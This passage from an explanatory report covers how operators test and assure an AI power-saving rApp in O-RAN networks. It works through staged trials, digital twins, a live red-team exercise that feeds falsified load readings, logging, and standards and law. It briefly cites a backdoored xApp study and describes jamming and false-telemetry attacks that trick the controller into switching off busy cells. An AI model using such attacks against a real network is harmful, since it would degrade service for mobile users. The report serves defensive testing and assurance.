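| A few cells | Effects on real users, and how staff respond | Rare failures | Service no worse than in similar cells on fixed thresholds for four weeks |
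| Wider use | Interactions between districts, and the full alarm workload | Attacks that nobody has tried | The same limits hold for two weeks after each expansion |

Four weeks of shadow mode would produce about 1.08 million load readings, but there will probably be few attacks, if any, in that time. The operator can test detection by feeding falsified readings to a separate copy of the defence.

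Shadow mode tests some decisions better than others. If the rApp is already in service and switches off a cell when the filter would have blocked the switch-off, the operator can see whether the coverage cell became congested. But if the rApp is also new, and fixed thresholds still run the network, the rApp may recommend switching off a cell that stays on, and the operator can't observe what the switch-off would have done.

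A first live trial might cover four sectors with eight capacity cells for four weeks, giving 224 cell-evenings. If nothing goes wrong, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.3%, provided the results are independent. If the eight cells tend to succeed or fail together, the trial provides only 28 independent results, one per evening, and the limit is about 10%. The trial is therefore better at finding problems that did not appear in the laboratory than at proving a low failure rate.

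Some of the four sectors should be neighbours, so that the operator can see any interaction between them. The operator should also judge false alarms by their rate per cell, because a rate that staff can handle across eight cells may be unmanageable across 400.

### What the test facilities leave out

Lacava and colleagues ran their backdoored xApp on Colosseum, an emulator that passes signals from real radios through computed radio channels. Researchers can use it to repeat a test under the same radio conditions, which is nearly impossible outdoors. Commercial RIC emulators can imitate many cells and phones at once, though the tests Alimohammadi and colleagues ran on one did not include radio effects.

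Over-the-air testbeds include those effects, usually on a small scale. Bogucka and colleagues used one cell, one Samsung phone, a software-defined radio and Amarisoft base-station software. The phone was 1 to 15 metres away. Without jamming, 95% of test packets made the round trip within 40 milliseconds. Continuous jamming raised that time to 80 milliseconds, and a jammer that switched on and off every 100 milliseconds raised it to 199 milliseconds, because the network had to resend more data.

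Their xApp responded by restricting the phone to slower but more robust coding, which reduced the times to 52.6 and 56.3 milliseconds. However, the experiment used a Python program in place of the near-real-time RIC, so it did not test a commercial RIC's timing or access controls. Bogucka and colleagues also say that the measurements available from the base-station software limited what their detector could do. A defence that works in a simulator may need data that an operator's equipment does not supply.

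A network digital twin lets an operator test actions on a copy of its own network. Belter and Głąbowski stress that predicting what an action will do is different from deciding whether to allow it. The operator still has to set the limits and account for prediction errors.

Suppose a twin assumes that all cells in a sector have the same capacity, as the earlier filter example did, but the capacity cell can carry twice as much traffic as the coverage cell. The coverage cell's load is 35% and the capacity cell's is 20%. If the capacity cell goes to sleep, the twin predicts a load of 35 + 20 = 55% on the coverage cell. The real load would be 35 + 2 × 20 = 75%, above the filter's limit of 70%.

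A twin can make this kind of error and still have a good average score. Operators avoid switching off busy cells, so their records contain few examples of what happens when a busy cell is switched off, and an attack causes such switch-offs. The operator should therefore measure the twin's errors on switch-offs separately. If 95% of those predictions are within 8 percentage points, the filter could reject any command with a predicted load above 62%.

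A digital twin can also mislead engineers who use it to choose settings. If they try 50 settings and keep the one that scores best, they will tend to pick one whose score benefits from the twin's errors. A final check on another simulator or a testbed can expose the inflated score.

### Attacking a live network safely

Laboratory tests cannot show whether an operator's alarms, staff and procedures work together. In a live red-team exercise, the operator authorises a team to attack part of its network. The most important attacks would harm users at busy hours, so it makes sense to split the exercise in two.

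In the evening, the test sector runs on fixed thresholds. The team sends false readings to the rApp and its defences, while a separate switch stops the resulting commands from reaching the base station. The team can then test the decisions made by the rApp and its defences at busy-hour loads without affecting users.

At night, the commands take effect, but the filter uses a stricter limit of 50%. Suppose the coverage cell's load is 25%, the capacity cell's is 15%, and the capacity cell again has twice the coverage cell's capacity. The team lowers the capacity cell's reported load to 5%. From the false report alone, the filter would predict 25 + 2 × 5 = 35% and allow a switch-off. Using a forecast of 14% instead, it should predict 25 + 2 × 14 = 53% and refuse. If the defence fails and the capacity cell is switched off, the coverage cell's real load rises to 55%, still well below the normal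 limit of 70%.

The night test could follow these steps:

1. Choose a few sectors that no hospital or emergency service depends on, and avoid nights with planned maintenance.
2. Calculate the worst result if every defence fails. Reduce the false change if that result would harm users.
3. Alter only the copy of the readings that the rApp and its defences receive. Other applications and the program that can abort the test continue to receive the true readings.
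4. Abort automatically if the coverage cell's load exceeds 60%, if users' speeds fall below a set limit, or if the test team's control program stops sending a signal every minute.
5. After an abort, restore the true readings and wake every capacity cell in the sector.
6. Label the test records so that nobody later uses them to train a model or calibrate a detector.

Restoring the true readings is not enough on its own, because the rApp may still leave the cells asleep. The abort threshold must also allow time for the cells to wake.

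The exercise tests staff more realistically if those on duty do not know about it, but a coordinator who does know must be able to distinguish it from a real attack that happens at the same time. Jamming should be tested in a shielded laboratory rather than in a live exercise, because it could affect phones outside the test sector and is illegal on public frequencies in many countries.

### What to test again after a change

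Test results apply to a particular model, set of applications and pattern of traffic.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Attack results, proofs and backdoor searches | All three, with new adaptive attacks | Simulator |
| New application | The list of who can alter data, and tests for conflicting commands | Permission checks, and joint tests with controllers that share its resources | Emulator |
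| Change in traffic | Forecasts, false-alarm rates and the twin's accuracy | Detector calibration and the count of outage decisions | Shadow mode |
| Base-station software update | Timing, normal error rates and the effects of commands | Detector calibration, wake-up tests and fallback tests | Radio testbed |

The change in the last row is easy to overlook because the model and the defence stay the same. Bogucka and colleagues point out that different schedulers, which divide radio capacity among phones, keep different average error rates. A scheduler update could therefore make their detector flag normal traffic as jamming or miss real jamming.

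Operators could automate much of this work. According to Katsis and colleagues, a study by Hoffmann and colleagues recommends automated testing and delivery of third-party applications, but treats this as software engineering rather than a security check. An operator would have to add attacks to the tests, because an application can work correctly and still give an attacker a new way to write false telemetry.

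Traffic changes don't follow a schedule, so the operator needs a trigger for re-testing. For example, it could re-test if false alarms double for two weeks or outage decisions exceed 5%. Until the tests are complete, the filter can use a stricter limit, which keeps more cells awake.

### Logs for reconstructing an incident

The O-RAN Alliance's mandatory requirements for security logs include the time of each event, the identity of the equipment that produced it, and protection against unauthorised reading or alteration. They also cover anomalous events. But a successful attack may never cause an alarm, so investigators also need records of decisions that looked normal. For each decision, the operator should keep:

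- the readings that the base station sent, and the readings that the model used;
- a fingerprint of the model file, along with the settings of the filter and detector;
- the model's command, the detector's score and any secret random numbers that the defence used;
- the command that reached the base station, and the load and user speeds that followed.

Suppose the rApp puts a busy cell to sleep. If the base station reported a load of 60% but the model read 12%, something changed the figure on the way. If both figures are 12% but the core network was carrying heavy traffic for that cell, the base station sent a false report or has a broken counter. If both are 60%, the likely cause is the model or its settings, and investigators can rerun the stored model on the same inputs.

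These records take up little space for the rApp, which handles 38,400 readings a day. An xApp that reads 160 four-byte numbers every 100 milliseconds would produce about 550 megabytes a day. An operator with hundreds of such xApps might keep complete records for a few weeks and store only the periods around alarms for longer. Clocks also have to agree closely, because if two machines' clocks differ by 200 milliseconds, investigators may not be able to tell which of two events in a 100-millisecond loop came first.

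### Standards and law in late 2026

The O-RAN Alliance's security requirements are industry specifications, which an operator can make binding on a vendor by contract. The Alliance's security group, WG11, also publishes test specifications and is working with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, on a programme that lets outside testers certify products. ETSI has published an older edition of the requirements but gives no warranty that it is accurate or complete.

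ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European Standard that covers AI in any industry. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must follow every applicable provision that uses "shall", while provisions that use "should" are recommendations.

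| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Operators test a system before deployment | Operators and developers use independent security testers |
| Updates | Operators and developers re-run evaluations on released models that they plan to use | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Recovery | Operators and developers write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Operators make sure that they can restore a known good state |
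| Logs | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour |
| New settings | Threat modelling covers risks from a new or changed setting | Developers keep a log of changes to the model's configuration |

The standard also requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify what attack strength they must withstand or what failure rate is acceptable, so the operator has to choose both.

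The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce them. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* presents the taxonomy as guidance to use alongside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The taxonomy can help operators and vendors describe threats in the same terms, but it is not a certification test.

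Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its paragraph on attacks, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates, according to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety law. The Annex III uses include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

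A network controller is not necessarily high-risk under the Act, whose 2024 text limits the critical-infrastructure category to safety components. A power-saving rApp that affects only energy use and connection speeds may fall outside that category, while a controller whose failure could endanger people is more likely to qualify. Operators need legal advice on each use, and telecoms security laws may apply either way.

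Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of robustness in numbers, even for a clearly high-risk system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help with the standards and measurement methods that would fill the gap. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist suggests keeping documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, both of which the staged tests could supply.

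An advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a report on AI threats to networks, according to Communications Daily's *AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC and Broader Trump Administration* (2025). The FCC (2026) then scheduled a vote for 24 March 2026 on a report about 6G risks. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) listed system-level failures and manipulation of algorithms among the AI risks in the 6G report.

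Ericsson's *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security* summarises the report's recommendations to industry, which are not binding on operators. They call for formal security standards for AI in critical communications, a detailed analysis of threats to 6G, and a "zero trust" design, in which no component gets access just because it is inside the network. Ericsson sells network equipment and helped lead the study.

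### An assurance argument for the power-saving rApp

An assurance argument sets out why an operator believes a system is safe enough to use, and what would change that judgement. The main claim for the rApp could be:

An attacker who can lower one cell's load reports by up to 20 percentage points cannot keep a busy capacity cell asleep for more than 15 minutes.

Here, a capacity cell is busy if putting it to sleep would push the coverage cell's load above 70%. The table divides the main claim into smaller ones. Its evidence column lists results the operator would need to obtain.

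| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Event that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses to switch off a busy cell | No failures in 3,000 simulated attacks, and a successful night test | The forecast and the cells' capacities are accurate | New housing, altered cell capacity or a sustained rise in forecast errors |
| If a busy cell is asleep anyway, a separate monitor orders it to wake within six minutes | Successful tests on the radio testbed and with recorded traffic | The core network's traffic figures are true | A break-in to the core network, or a change in how it reports traffic |
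| The base station wakes the cell within five minutes | 300 wake-up tests with no failures | The base station obeys the command | A base-station software update or a failed wake-up |
| No other application can cancel the wake-up | Joint tests with every application that can switch cells | Permissions have not changed | A new application or permission |

The monitor receives new core-network figures every five minutes and takes up to one minute to act on them. The cell then takes five minutes to wake, so the whole process takes at most 11 minutes, which leaves four to spare.

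The monitor uses core-network traffic because false reports from the coverage cell could defeat the base station's own wake-up rule.

The operator cannot calculate the chance that the filter and the monitor both fail by multiplying their failure rates, because both use the same figures for cell capacity and one wrong entry could make them fail together.

The claim does not cover a backdoor in the rApp, two dishonest cells, or an attacker who controls the base station and can ignore the wake-up command. Each of these cases would need its own argument. If any event in the last column occurs, the affected sectors should switch to fixed thresholds until the operator has repeated the relevant tests.
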